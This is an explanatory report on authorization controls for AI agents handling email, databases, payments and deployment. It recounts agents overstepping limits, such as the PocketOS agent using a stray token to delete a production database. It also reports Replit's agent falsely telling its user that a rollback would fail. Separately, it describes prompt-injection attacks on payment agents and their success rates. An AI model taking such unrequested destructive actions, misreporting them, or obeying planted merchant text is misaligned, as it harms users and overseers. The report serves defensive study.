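Two competing defences, ARGUS and MELON, allowed similar numbers of attacks, but agents using them completed only 42% to 60% of the ordinary tasks. On a different benchmark, AgentTrap, AIRGuard reduced useful work by at most four percentage points, so the loss depends heavily on the tasks. Putting the same policy in the model's instructions, without a check outside the model, helped much less. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, it reduced the rate of successful attacks only from 22% to 17%.

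These results are encouraging but only indirect evidence about email. DTAP-150 covers files, code, finance, law and telecoms, and half of its malicious tasks use a malicious request rather than planted text. AgentTrap covers add-ons and helper files. Some of AIRGuard's successes also came from blocking too broadly. In one case, it refused to let the agent read an ordinary list of vendors, which happened to disrupt the attack.

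AIRGuard let through 17 AgentTrap attacks on the two GPT models, and in 11 of them it did not classify the decisive action as risky. Missing the stolen reset link in a reply would be the same kind of failure. AIRGuard also depends on an uncertain estimate of which material prompted an action. CaMeL largely avoids this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model, so it can offer a guarantee that AIRGuard can't.

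### How often injections succeed in 2026

Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions, and the models have become better at this. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The review of Anthropic's September models found that resistance to indirect injection had improved again.

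TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* summarizes OpenAI's August 2026 tests of how often prompt injection succeeds against GPT-5.6. Direct attacks written by an AI model trained for the purpose succeeded against the Sol version about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded far more often, at 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The difference matters for email because instructions hidden in a stranger's message are an indirect attack. OpenAI has released newer models since these tests.

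A rate of 3.77% might be tolerable for an honest mistake. An attacker, however, can send another email at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.0377, the chance of at least one success reaches about 50% after 18 emails and 98% after 100. The attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. At Luna's rate of 2.94%, an attacker who sent one email to each of 10,000 similar assistants would succeed about 294 times.

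These calculations are only illustrations. TechRepublic points out that the percentages measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. Attempts also aren't independent. An email that fails once will often fail again, so the formula overstates the risk from an attacker who keeps sending the same text, but it understates the risk from one who learns from each failure. Radware's first attempts at ShadowLeak failed, later ones worked some of the time, and the final version worked every time in repeated tests. VentureBeat reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, persistent attackers got past the defences of Claude Opus 4.6 more than half the time. An attacker with access to the same product can practise in private and send the victim only the version that works.

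### Email under the four conditions

A check can stop a harmful action only if the action passes through it, and this is the condition that email agents most easily fail. An agent can leak a mailbox through a web request, a link in an answer or a chat message, and some of these actions happen on the provider's servers. A company that checks only the send function leaves open the routes that EchoLeak and ShadowLeak used.

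If every outgoing route passes through the check, a message to an unknown recipient is easy to recognise. A harmful message to a permitted recipient is hard to recognise unless the software has tracked where its contents came from. The policy must also block that message but allow ordinary replies, and so far every design that does this prevents some useful work or makes the protection less certain.

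Refusing to send an email is usually safe, since most emails can wait and a sent email can't be recalled. If an email is urgent, such as a cancellation on the last day of a contract, the assistant should quickly pass it to a person.

An authorization layer can therefore prevent an email agent from sending secrets to strangers, but it can only limit what the agent sends to approved recipients. It can't stop the agent from giving its user a false summary. For the invoice company, the best arrangement is probably to keep password-reset messages out of the mailbox the assistant reads, let it reply by itself only to approved addresses, and have it save all other replies as drafts. The new customer would wait a little longer to learn the opening hours, but a stranger couldn't use hidden text to make the assistant reveal a reset link.

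## Databases: valid commands that destroy data

The attacks on email agents all needed someone to mislead the agent, but a database agent can do as much damage by running a valid command in the wrong place, with no attacker involved.

Suppose the invoice company keeps two copies of its supplier database. The business runs on the production copy, and staff try out changes on the staging copy. The assistant has a new weekly job, deleting inactive suppliers from staging. This could go wrong in two ways:

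- The assistant tries to delete the whole table of suppliers. Its job never calls for this, so the policy can forbid the command everywhere.
- The assistant runs its usual cleanup while connected to production. The policy permits the command, but the assistant has aimed it at the wrong object.

Checking only the command would stop the whole-table deletion but not the misdirected cleanup. To catch both, the check must also identify which copy the command will reach.

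The misdirected cleanup is possible because the assistant has excess authority, which is permission beyond what the task needs. The job requires changes to staging only, so a credential that also works on production carries excess authority even if the assistant never uses it there. The damage then depends on whether the action is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effect with acceptable effort or expense. This depends partly on the surrounding system, since the same delete command may move a file to a recycle bin or erase it at once.

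Antipov (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data (*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*).

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In the best-documented case, on 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes car rental software. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. Crane was using the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

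1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files, at the cloud provider Railway.
3. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request containing the operation "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
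5. The volume held the production database. By Crane's account it also held the volume's backups, and the newest other copy was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits the deletion request, which identified the volume only by a string of characters that didn't mark it as production.

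Some critics blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. But the agent could read the file containing the token, so it could do whatever the token allowed. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains that the token had the widest scope Railway offers, which covers everything in the account. He acknowledges that Railway's interface didn't make the choice of scope obvious. Crane had complained that nobody could narrow these tokens at all, but Abdelwahab lists some that work only within one workspace, project or environment. Those limits restrict where a token works more than what it can do, so a project token made for managing domains might still have been able to delete that project's data.

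### The recovery, and where accounts conflict

Crane confirmed on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Railway also added delayed deletion to its API. Under delayed deletion, a service marks data as deleted but erases it only after a set period. Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour delay, which now also applies to deletions through the API, according to the company's release notes of 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

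Accounts differ on what the agent had been doing. Crane describes only "a routine task" in staging. A commentary from the technical publisher O'Reilly calls it routine database maintenance, but later describes a task in staging. If it was database maintenance, a deletion would be closer to the assigned work. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody asked for a deletion. Outsiders can't judge how far the agent strayed from its original instruction without seeing that instruction.

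The sources also conflict on whether PocketOS lost data permanently. Techzine reports that the company could not fully recover its recent months of data, and Halamish and Tokarev likewise count some of it as lost. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss". Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. The reports of permanent loss are probably based on Crane's first post, which predates the recovery. Full recovery seems more likely, but Railway has an obvious interest in reporting one, and Crane confirmed the recovery only briefly, without specifying how much data came back.

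### Replit and the television edit

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database during a code freeze. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

The third case is much less certain. In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the season. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent,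 then denied that one had acted independently, and finally blamed a "human factor" at Mastiff. TV4 also said that Mastiff's backup had failed, though the raw footage survived. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* notes that nobody has explained what the agent, if there was one, had been told to do.

A fair test of authorization is whether someone could have written the rule that was needed before the loss.

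| Case | A rule that would have stopped it | Could someone have written it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The coding agent may not delete storage volumes. | Yes, but the agent used a general command to send a web request, so a check on tool names alone would have missed it. |
| Replit | Nothing may change production during a freeze. | Yes. Lemkin had already given the instruction, but no software enforced it. |
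| Television edit | The agent may not delete finished episodes. | Probably, if an agent deleted them. If a person did, a rule for agents would not have helped. |

These rules are broad enough that people can write them without predicting specific failures, such as a credential mismatch leading an agent to delete a disk. But broad rules also block useful work. The PocketOS rule would stop the agent from removing a staging volume that really was in the way, so someone would have to remove it by hand.

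PocketOS's and Lemkin's rules were both instructions that the model could disregard. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, writes that Replit's design at the time could not enforce a true freeze.

Railway had a clearer warning than its customers. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, the customer antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgres volume lost*, asked for help after deleting the wrong production volume through the same API call. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway therefore knew about the gap and had already built the remedy for its dashboard.

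### Keeping agents away from live data

According to Replit's documentation, each app now has a development database, which the agent can change, and a production database, which it cannot. Lemkin did not have this separation. The agent usually reads live data through a read-only replica, a continuously updated copy that it can query but not change. A mistaken deletion command sent to the replica fails even if the agent misidentifies the database. The replica does not prevent leaks, because the agent can still read private data in it.

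Changes to the structure of the development database reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and applies them after the user approves. This gives the agent a limited way to affect live data. For example, if the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, the column's data is lost.

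Two environments can also share a database without anyone noticing. In Replit's older system, copying an app copied the address of its database, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases in June 2026.

Narrow tokens apply the principle of least privilege to credentials, but every token within the agent's reach has to be narrow, or a sandbox has to hide the others. The O'Reilly commentary says that the PocketOS agent searched for a better token and found one, and that the same thing had happened to one of the writer's clients. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's newer connection for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of functions, uses short-lived tokens and stores none of them on disk. An agent can still give a fixed function the wrong ID, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that it cannot "go rogue" is too strong.

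Transactions offer protection inside the database. A transaction is a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all, and until the final "commit" step, software can cancel the whole group. Suppose the assistant means to correct Harrow Print's address but leaves the supplier's name out of the command:

1. The software starts a transaction and runs the command, which changes the address of all 312 suppliers.
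2. It counts the changed rows and compares the total with a limit of 5.
3. It cancels the transaction, and the old addresses remain.

Whoever set this limit didn't need to foresee the missing name, but the limit has no effect on a request like the one at PocketOS, which removed the disk that stored the database.

### Why undo covers what nobody foresaw

A policy has to describe a harmful action before it happens, but undoing it only requires that the earlier state was kept. A service that holds a deleted volume for 48 hours can restore it after a credential mismatch, a developer's confusion or an entirely new kind of failure. Railway's dashboard already protected people who deleted a volume by mistake in this way, and the same protection would have worked just as well for an agent.

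The three cases show several requirements for recovering destroyed data. A working copy has to exist, and Mastiff had none. The agent must not be able to destroy the copy along with the original, which Crane says happened at PocketOS. Staff also shouldn't rely on the agent to tell them whether recovery is possible, since Lemkin would have lost the data by believing it.

Someone must also notice the deletion before the recovery period ends. If an agent deletes a database at 4 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour recovery period ends at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before an office closed for the weekend reopens. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days, which seems safer for a small company.

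Even a perfect recovery doesn't undo the harm done before it. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers had already spent a Saturday without bookings. Restoring a database also can't recall an email or payment sent because of a wrong record.

### Small wrong edits

Backups work best against damage that someone notices quickly. A missing database is hard to overlook, but a wrong value can go unnoticed for months. Suppose Harrow Print allows the company 60 days to pay, and the assistant enters 6. The assistant has permission to change this field, and 6 is a valid value, so the authorization layer allows the edit. The company then pays every Harrow Print invoice 54 days early.

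In silent corruption, data becomes wrong without an error message or an interruption. The nightly backup copies the wrong data. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, after a month all of them contain the mistake.

Older backups are of limited help because restoring one also removes the correct edits made since. If the assistant makes 200 edits a day and gets one of them wrong, restoring a backup from 90 days ago would remove 90 mistakes and 17,910 correct edits. A log of each edit's old and new values is more useful because staff can reverse a single edit, although they have to find it first.

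Two older techniques catch some of these errors. One is the integrity constraint, a condition that the database applies to every change, whoever makes it. It can require that each invoice belong to an existing supplier, or that no supplier have two invoices with the same number. The second rule would stop the assistant from entering the same Harrow Print invoice twice. But constraints test only whether data is consistent, so they would accept payment terms of either 6 or 60, even if the value entered was wrong.

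Reconciliation compares two records of the same facts from different sources. The company could compare its supplier records with the signed contracts each month and find the 6. After PocketOS restored its old backup, it discovered that the payment service Stripe was still billing some newer customers who no longer existed in its database. The comparison works only if the records are independent, so it would miss the error if the assistant had copied the same misreading into both.

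### Clark and Wilson's well-formed transactions

David Clark and David Wilson built a security model around these techniques in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military security was mainly about keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records. For example, an accountant makes matching entries in two accounts instead of overwriting a balance, so that comparing the accounts reveals a mistake in either one.

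Clark and Wilson called a change of this kind a well-formed transaction. Users may alter protected data only through approved procedures that keep it valid. If *I* is the set of integrity conditions, *s* is the state of the data and *x* is the input, an approved procedure *T* must satisfy:

I(s) ⇒ I(T(s, x)) for every state s and every input x

If a database starts out valid and changes only through procedures that keep it valid, it stays valid no matter how many of them run or in what order. This suits agents because nobody can predict the order of an agent's steps.

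Clark and Wilson add procedures to the subjects and objects of the access matrix, so a permission takes the form "this user may run this procedure on this data". Their model also requires a permanent log and separate checks that the data is valid to begin with. Procedures that take in outside data must turn it into valid data or reject it. People who approve a procedure may not run it.

Under this model, the invoice assistant would lose its general permission to edit the accounts and instead use a procedure for recording invoices. The procedure takes an order number, an invoice number and an amount. It rejects the invoice if the order doesn't exist, the invoice number has already been recorded or the amount differs from the order. Otherwise it makes both accounting entries and logs them. If the assistant reads "1.840,00" as 184,000, the procedure rejects the invoice because the order is for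 €1,840.

The formula guarantees only the conditions that someone put into *I*. An invoice for leaflets that never arrived can still match its order. Clark and Wilson address this with separation of duty, in which different people order goods, confirm delivery and approve payment. This would do little to protect the company if the assistant also filled in the delivery records.

The model fits routine bookkeeping better than software development, where an agent's job may be to change the database's structure or procedures. It also has to cover the layers beneath the database, because deleting a storage volume removes the constraints, the procedures and any log on the same disk along with the data.

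### Databases under the four conditions

The verdict depends on the kind of damage.

| Failure | Reaches the check | Looks different there | Policy can forbid it | Refusal does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a live volume with a token found on disk | Only if the provider checks it, or the agent has no other route | Yes, if the check knows what the volume holds | Yes | Usually |
| Running a staging cleanup on production | Yes, if the agent's connection passes through the check | Only if the check knows which database will receive the command | Yes | Usually |
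| Entering a plausible but wrong value | Yes | No, unless the check has an independent record | Not without blocking correct edits too | Not always, because records go out of date |

Refusing a deletion is usually safe because the data can still be deleted later. But if the disk is nearly full, blocking a cleanup could stop the database from accepting new bookings.

An authorization layer can therefore prevent mass deletion if it covers every route to the data and can distinguish live data from test data. Companies should still add delayed deletion, because neither condition was met at PocketOS. For small wrong edits, authorization can only restrict which fields an agent may change, and the company has to find the errors by comparing its records with data the agent didn't write.

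## Payments: permitted transfers that add up to a loss

A payment request states most of the facts a policy needs, unlike a supplier record, where a wrong value can look like a right one. AP2's *Payment Mandate*, part of a payment protocol from Google, requires a payee, a currency code and an amount in whole cents, so $279.99 appears as 27999. A check can compare the payee with a list and the amount with a limit, without judging anyone's intentions. This is why the replayed attacks on a simulated bank produced no payment to a forbidden recipient when the check was on.

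The invoice company can still lose money through payments that its policy permits:

- **A plausible payee.** The approved list includes an online marketplace. A dishonest seller there persuades the assistant to buy toner that never arrives, and the payment request names only the marketplace. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, warn that the merchant a user approves in a marketplace may not be the one that supplies the goods.
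- **A poor purchase within budget.** In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, with a limit of $1,500, and the cheapest ticket costs $847. A check on the amount would also allow a ticket for $1,400.
- **Many small transfers.** Someone who has taken over an approved supplier's account gets the assistant to send €400 a hundred times. Each transfer is far below the €5,000 limit, but together they come to €40,000.

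A payment request doesn't contain the facts about the goods that the check would need to catch the toner and the overpriced ticket. The check can catch the small transfers just by storing earlier payments and adding them up.

### What the sample limits allow

The Open Agent Passport, the specification for checking each tool call, includes a sample passport with three limits: $5,000 per transfer, $25,000 a day and 60 calls a minute. Suppose the software enforces the first and the last but judges each amount alone. A hijacked agent could then send:

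60 × $5,000 = $300,000 a minute

That is $432 million a day, if the account held that much. With the daily cap in force, the sixth full-size transfer fails and the day's loss stops at $25,000.

The sample passport lists the daily cap, but the rules Uchibeke published with it don't apply the cap. Those rules use "no external state", so they can't look up the day's total so far. An operator could add that total to each request, but the decision would then be only as reliable as the software that keeps the total.

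Even an enforced cap renews itself every day. If *C* is the cap and *d* is the number of days on which bad payments go out before someone stops them, then:

loss ≤ C × d

Suppose a company limits payments to $25,000 per calendar day, and a theft that starts at 4 p.m. on Friday goes unnoticed until 9 a.m. on Monday. The thief could take the full amount on each of four calendar days, for a total of $100,000. Applying the same limit to any 24-hour period would reduce the possible loss to $75,000, because the thief could use the full allowance only three times in those 65 hours. It would also stop a thief from taking $25,000 just before midnight and another $25,000 just after.

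The formula offers less reassurance about slow theft. Someone who takes $200 a day stays far below the cap and might take $73,000 over a year without being noticed. A lower cap would not help much, because the company needs most of the allowance for genuine payments. Staff have to find such theft by comparing payments with orders and deliveries.

### Why a running total needs shared state

A company often runs several copies of its check, so that payments continue if one server fails. All the copies need shared state, here a single record of the day's total that each of them reads and updates. Suppose the total is $21,000 and two copies each receive a request for $3,000 at the same moment:

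1. Both copies read the total of $21,000.
2. Both calculate a new total of $24,000, which is under the cap.
3. Both allow the payment, and the real total reaches $27,000.

The fix is to read and update the total in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The second request would then fail because the total would already be $24,000. If each server kept its own total, the real cap would be $25,000 times the number of servers. Giving ten agents separate caps on one bank account has the same effect.

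A shared total also creates problems. If the servers can't reach it, they must stop all payments or risk exceeding the cap. Payments the bank hasn't yet confirmed must count provisionally toward the total, or the agent could overspend while it waits. An attacker can also use up the day's allowance on worthless orders so that genuine invoices go unpaid.

Surapani and colleagues list seven requirements for agent authorization and call the requirement to limit combined effects the least satisfied. None of the ten families of mechanisms they compared met it more than partially. This is because a credential specifies what the agent may do but not which task an action belongs to, so the service receiving it can't compare the agent's accumulated actions with the scope of that task.

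Their requirement is mainly about information, though. An assistant that can read a calendar, an inbox and a contact list can infer things that none of them reveals alone, and nobody knows how to add up such inferences. Payments are much easier to add up because each one has an amount. A company that doesn't enforce its daily limit on total payments can fix that with known engineering methods.

### How AP2 works

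Google announced AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. Its central idea is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user has authorized. A digital signature lets anyone with the matching public key confirm who signed a document and that nobody has changed it since.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the main specification, defines five roles. They are the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, a credential provider such as a digital wallet, and a "trusted surface", which is a screen that no language model controls. Suppose the manager asks a shopping agent for a label printer and stays to approve the purchase:

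1. The agent finds a printer and fills a cart. The merchant signs a checkout record that lists the items and the price.
2. The agent asks the wallet which payment methods are available and picks a card.
3. The agent drafts a checkout mandate, which covers the goods, and a payment mandate, which covers the payee, the amount and the card. Both contain a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the merchant's signed record.
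4. The trusted surface shows the drafts to the manager. After the manager approves, for example with a fingerprint, it signs both mandates.
5. The wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches its own record. Its processor checks the token and takes the payment, and signed receipts go back to the agent.

If the manager won't be present for a purchase, they sign *open* mandates beforehand. These specify the agent's key and can list permitted payees, a price range, acceptable products and an expiry date. The agent later signs *closed* mandates for a particular purchase, and the wallet and merchant check that the purchase fits the manager's limits.

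| Question | Do valid signatures answer it? |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the cart since the merchant signed it? | Yes |
| Does this payment belong to this cart? | Yes |
| Did the user approve the purchase, or limits that cover it? | Yes, if the trusted surface showed the mandates accurately |
| Is this the product the user wanted? | No |
| Is the merchant's description true? | No |
| Has the agent already spent the budget? | No, someone has to keep a total |

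AP2 includes a budget limit for repeated purchases and requires whoever verifies the mandate to add each new amount to the earlier ones. Implementations may not yet fully support this. According to its documentation, FARIGate, a product that checks AP2 mandates, records the budget limit but does not yet enforce it across payments.

The units of a spending limit can also be unclear. AP2 defines the top of a price range as a whole number of cents, but the example on the same page gives 100.50. A developer who confuses dollars with cents could set a limit 100 times too high.

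A dishonest agent might also try to use one open mandate for several purchases at once. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* makes the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent, which the language model runs, responsible for avoiding this. Wallets, card networks and processors "MAY" reject the extra purchases but don't have to, so the firmest duty falls on the possible attacker. The documentation suggests elsewhere that ordinary code could check each closed mandate before the agent signs it, but only as one option. A stronger rule would require the wallet to reject the extra purchases, because an attacker who controls the agent usually doesn't control the wallet.

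### Attacks that leave the signatures valid

AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treat every agent as a potential attacker. They argue that the limits in the mandates keep the worst case "strictly bounded".

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi et al., 2026) reports the first published attacks on the protocol and concludes that mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning behind it. The test consisted of only ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a much larger test on version 0.2, in which the user is honest and a dishonest merchant hides the attack in a product description.

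| Attack | What the merchant's text contains | What the agent does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | An instruction to look up another customer's payment methods | Retrieves a label for the victim's card, such as its last four digits | 90% |
| Branded Whisper | An instruction to alter the cart | Produces a cart with an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total | 56% |
| Selection Whisper | A false claim, for example that the cheaper product is no longer sold | Chooses a more expensive product | 73.3% |

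These rates are for small, cheap Gemini models, the kind that AP2's sample agents use by default. They also reflect a well-prepared attacker, because the researchers refined the wording of their attacks over several rounds and these rates come from the last one. But the false claims worked at least some of the time on all 17 Google models tested. They worked on one model from another company only 1.2% of the time, which suggests that training can help. A newer model isn't necessarily safer, since the 73.3% rate is for the successor to a model that chose the more expensive product only 23.3% of the time.

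The sample agent that Louck and colleagues tested left the list of limits meant to contain such attacks empty, and AP2's software finds no violations in an empty list. A second sample agent, for purchases without the user present, does set permitted payees and a price range, but the researchers have not yet tested the false claims on it live. In the tested scenario, the user still confirms the cart. A careful user might notice an extra item, but would have little reason to doubt that the cheaper product was no longer available.

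Ordinary software can catch the first two attacks. Louck and colleagues built a defence called A-VIP, which lets the agent look up payment methods only for the logged-in user and compares every line of the cart with what the shop displayed. These checks blocked both attacks without blocking any legitimate purchases. The false claim is harder to catch because the resulting cart matches the shop's listing exactly. A-VIP can only ask the user to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive of two suitable products, and it doesn't ask if the user has set a budget, so the $1,400 ticket to Tokyo would go through without confirmation.

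Aviv and colleagues also conclude that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent. They catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high in at least one type of system. They demonstrated all eight, but on a system they built themselves, because no complete public deployment existed. The ratings partly reflect their own judgement, so they are more useful for deciding what to fix first than for estimating how often attacks will happen.

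### Schemes from the card networks

Visa and Mastercard have developed schemes that address other parts of the problem. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, agents sign their requests to a shop's website so that the shop can tell a recognised agent from an unknown bot. This helps with authentication but doesn't stop a recognised agent from buying the wrong thing.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, also from 2025, replaces the card number with a token for one agent. Mastercard has since added Verifiable Intent, which produces a proof of what the customer authorized. Louck and colleagues classify it as evidence for settling disputes after a payment, not as a control that can stop one.

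The cryptocurrency company Coinbase has developed x402, which lets a program pay for something in digital currency as part of a web request. It can work with AP2, whose documentation includes an example that uses x402 to make the payment. A bad purchase is harder to undo when it is made in cryptocurrency, because a customer can often dispute a card payment through the bank that issued the card but usually has no similar remedy for a completed cryptocurrency transfer.

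Visa's scheme addresses the most pressing problem for a shop worried about fake agents, while Mastercard's proof is probably more useful to a bank handling complaints. AP2 is the most relevant to an authorization layer because its open mandates contain limits that software can check before the money moves. None of the schemes can verify that a merchant's description is true.

### Who bears the loss

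A payment is *technically* authorized if the software's checks allow it. Whether it is *legally* authorized depends on the customer's consent and the law, and legal authorization usually determines who bears the loss.

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. If a thief uses a stolen card or password, the customer's loss is usually limited to $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and it can reach $500 or more if they wait. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. According to the official commentary, this applies even if the person exceeds the customer's instructions.

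The rule was written with people such as relatives and co-workers in mind. If it applies to agents in the same way, a customer who shares a password with an agent could bear the full cost of its mistakes. Liability is less clear when a criminal uses hidden text to take over the agent, because the customer never agreed to help the criminal. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that regulators have said the law on consent and liability may need clarification.

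Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, which a new regulation is due to replace, a payment is authorized only if the payer agreed to it in the way arranged with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, and a record that someone used the correct login doesn't necessarily prove consent. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss from a stolen card or login, or all of it if they were grossly negligent in protecting their login details. A bank could argue that giving a password to an agent was consent or gross negligence, and the customer could dispute both claims.

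Both sets of rules mainly protect consumers. Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts, and EU law allows banks and larger business customers to agree on different terms. The invoice company should therefore read its contract before connecting the assistant to its account.

### The banks' restrictions of October 2026

In October 2026 several large American banks acted against outside agents that log in with a customer's password. The first four rows of the table are based on National Law Review's account.

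| Institution | Measure | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks outside agents from logging in as the customer | Agents can read balances and similar data through services such as Plaid |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorized agents, with 10 to 20 attempts a week to move client money | The firm is developing connections that can read data but not move money |
| Citigroup | Does not let outside agents log in or make transactions | Limited read-only access through approved providers |
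| Wells Fargo | No general block, but new terms from 24 November put the risk on the customer | Customers can use agents at their own risk |
| Bank of America | Restricts agents' access while it works on rules for liability | Its chief executive wants a person to authorize money leaving an account |

The details on Bank of America come from IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Morgan Stanley also began blocking outside agents, although a spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its systems. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, which draws on reports by Reuters and Axios, found no confirmed case of a customer losing money.

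Banks have a good security argument against agents using a customer's password. An agent that logs in this way has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did. The bank can't apply a $500 limit to the agent if it can't tell the agent from the customer.

Banks also have a commercial motive for blocking outside agents. An agent could move savings from an account that pays about 0.1% interest to one that pays 3.3% or more, and National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, that moves customers' money to earn more interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). The security problem is real, but it doesn't justify refusing agents that use a separate login with strict limits. Whether banks allow such agents would be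 a better test of whether safety is their main concern.

New contract terms also shift risk to customers. Under JPMorgan's terms from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorizes everything the agent does. Wells Fargo's terms are similar. US law doesn't let consumers waive their rights under the statute behind Regulation E, so these terms can't make a customer pay for a transfer the statute treats as unauthorized. They will probably matter most when it's unclear whether a transfer was authorized, such as when an agent has been hijacked.

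Some agent developers offer compensation. Meta's personal agent, Muse, comes with free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for losses and other problems, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. That would cover the ticket to Tokyo, but only a small part of the $25,000 that could be lost in a day under the sample passport's cap.

### Payments under the four conditions

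The invoice assistant's payments all go through the company's check as long as the payment function is its only way to move money. An agent that can also log in to the bank's website can bypass that check, and the bank will treat its requests as the customer's.

An automated check can easily recognise and block a payment that goes to an unlisted account or exceeds the limit. It can detect a large sum split into small transfers just as easily if it has a reliable total of the amount sent. But a bad purchase from an approved seller at a permitted price looks the same as a good one, so the check can't block it without blocking good purchases too, unless it has other information, such as a delivery record or a list of current prices.

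Refusing a payment is usually cheaper than trying to recover one, but a cap reached at 3 p.m. can block a tax payment due that day. The company should let the assistant pass such a payment to a staff member, who can approve it without raising the cap for other payments.

An authorization layer can therefore prevent payments to strangers and limit the total loss, but it can't ensure that the money is well spent. The invoice company could also give the assistant a separate bank account with no overdraft and move in only enough money for the day's expected invoices. The bank then keeps a running total in the form of the balance, which limits the loss even if someone bypasses the company's own check.

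## Code deployment: actions that create new authority

Unlike a payment, which is over once the bank has made it, a released program can go on acting for years. Suppose the invoice company has a small program that emails the day's invoices to the company's accountant every night. A coding agent maintains the program, and the policy lets the agent deploy new versions, or put them into live use.

1. The manager asks the agent to add a monthly statement for each supplier.
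2. The agent writes version 12 and runs the tests, which pass.
3. The agent requests the tool call "deploy version 12", and the check allows it.
4. On the first of the next month, a faulty database query makes version 12 email every supplier a statement that includes all the other suppliers' prices.

The agent made one permitted tool call. The program later sent the emails with its own credentials, so none of them passed through the check, which covers only the agent's calls. Even a rule forbidding the agent to email suppliers would not have stopped them.

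### Why the check can't work out what version 12 will do

The check could examine the code before allowing the deployment. This would catch many mistakes, but Rice's theorem, published in 1953, limits how well it can work. The theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

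The reason is easiest to follow with an example. Imagine a perfect leak detector that can tell whether any given program will ever email out the supplier list. Take any program Q that only does calculations, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run Q.
2. When Q finishes, email the supplier list to a stranger.

The new program leaks the list if and only if Q finishes. The detector could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

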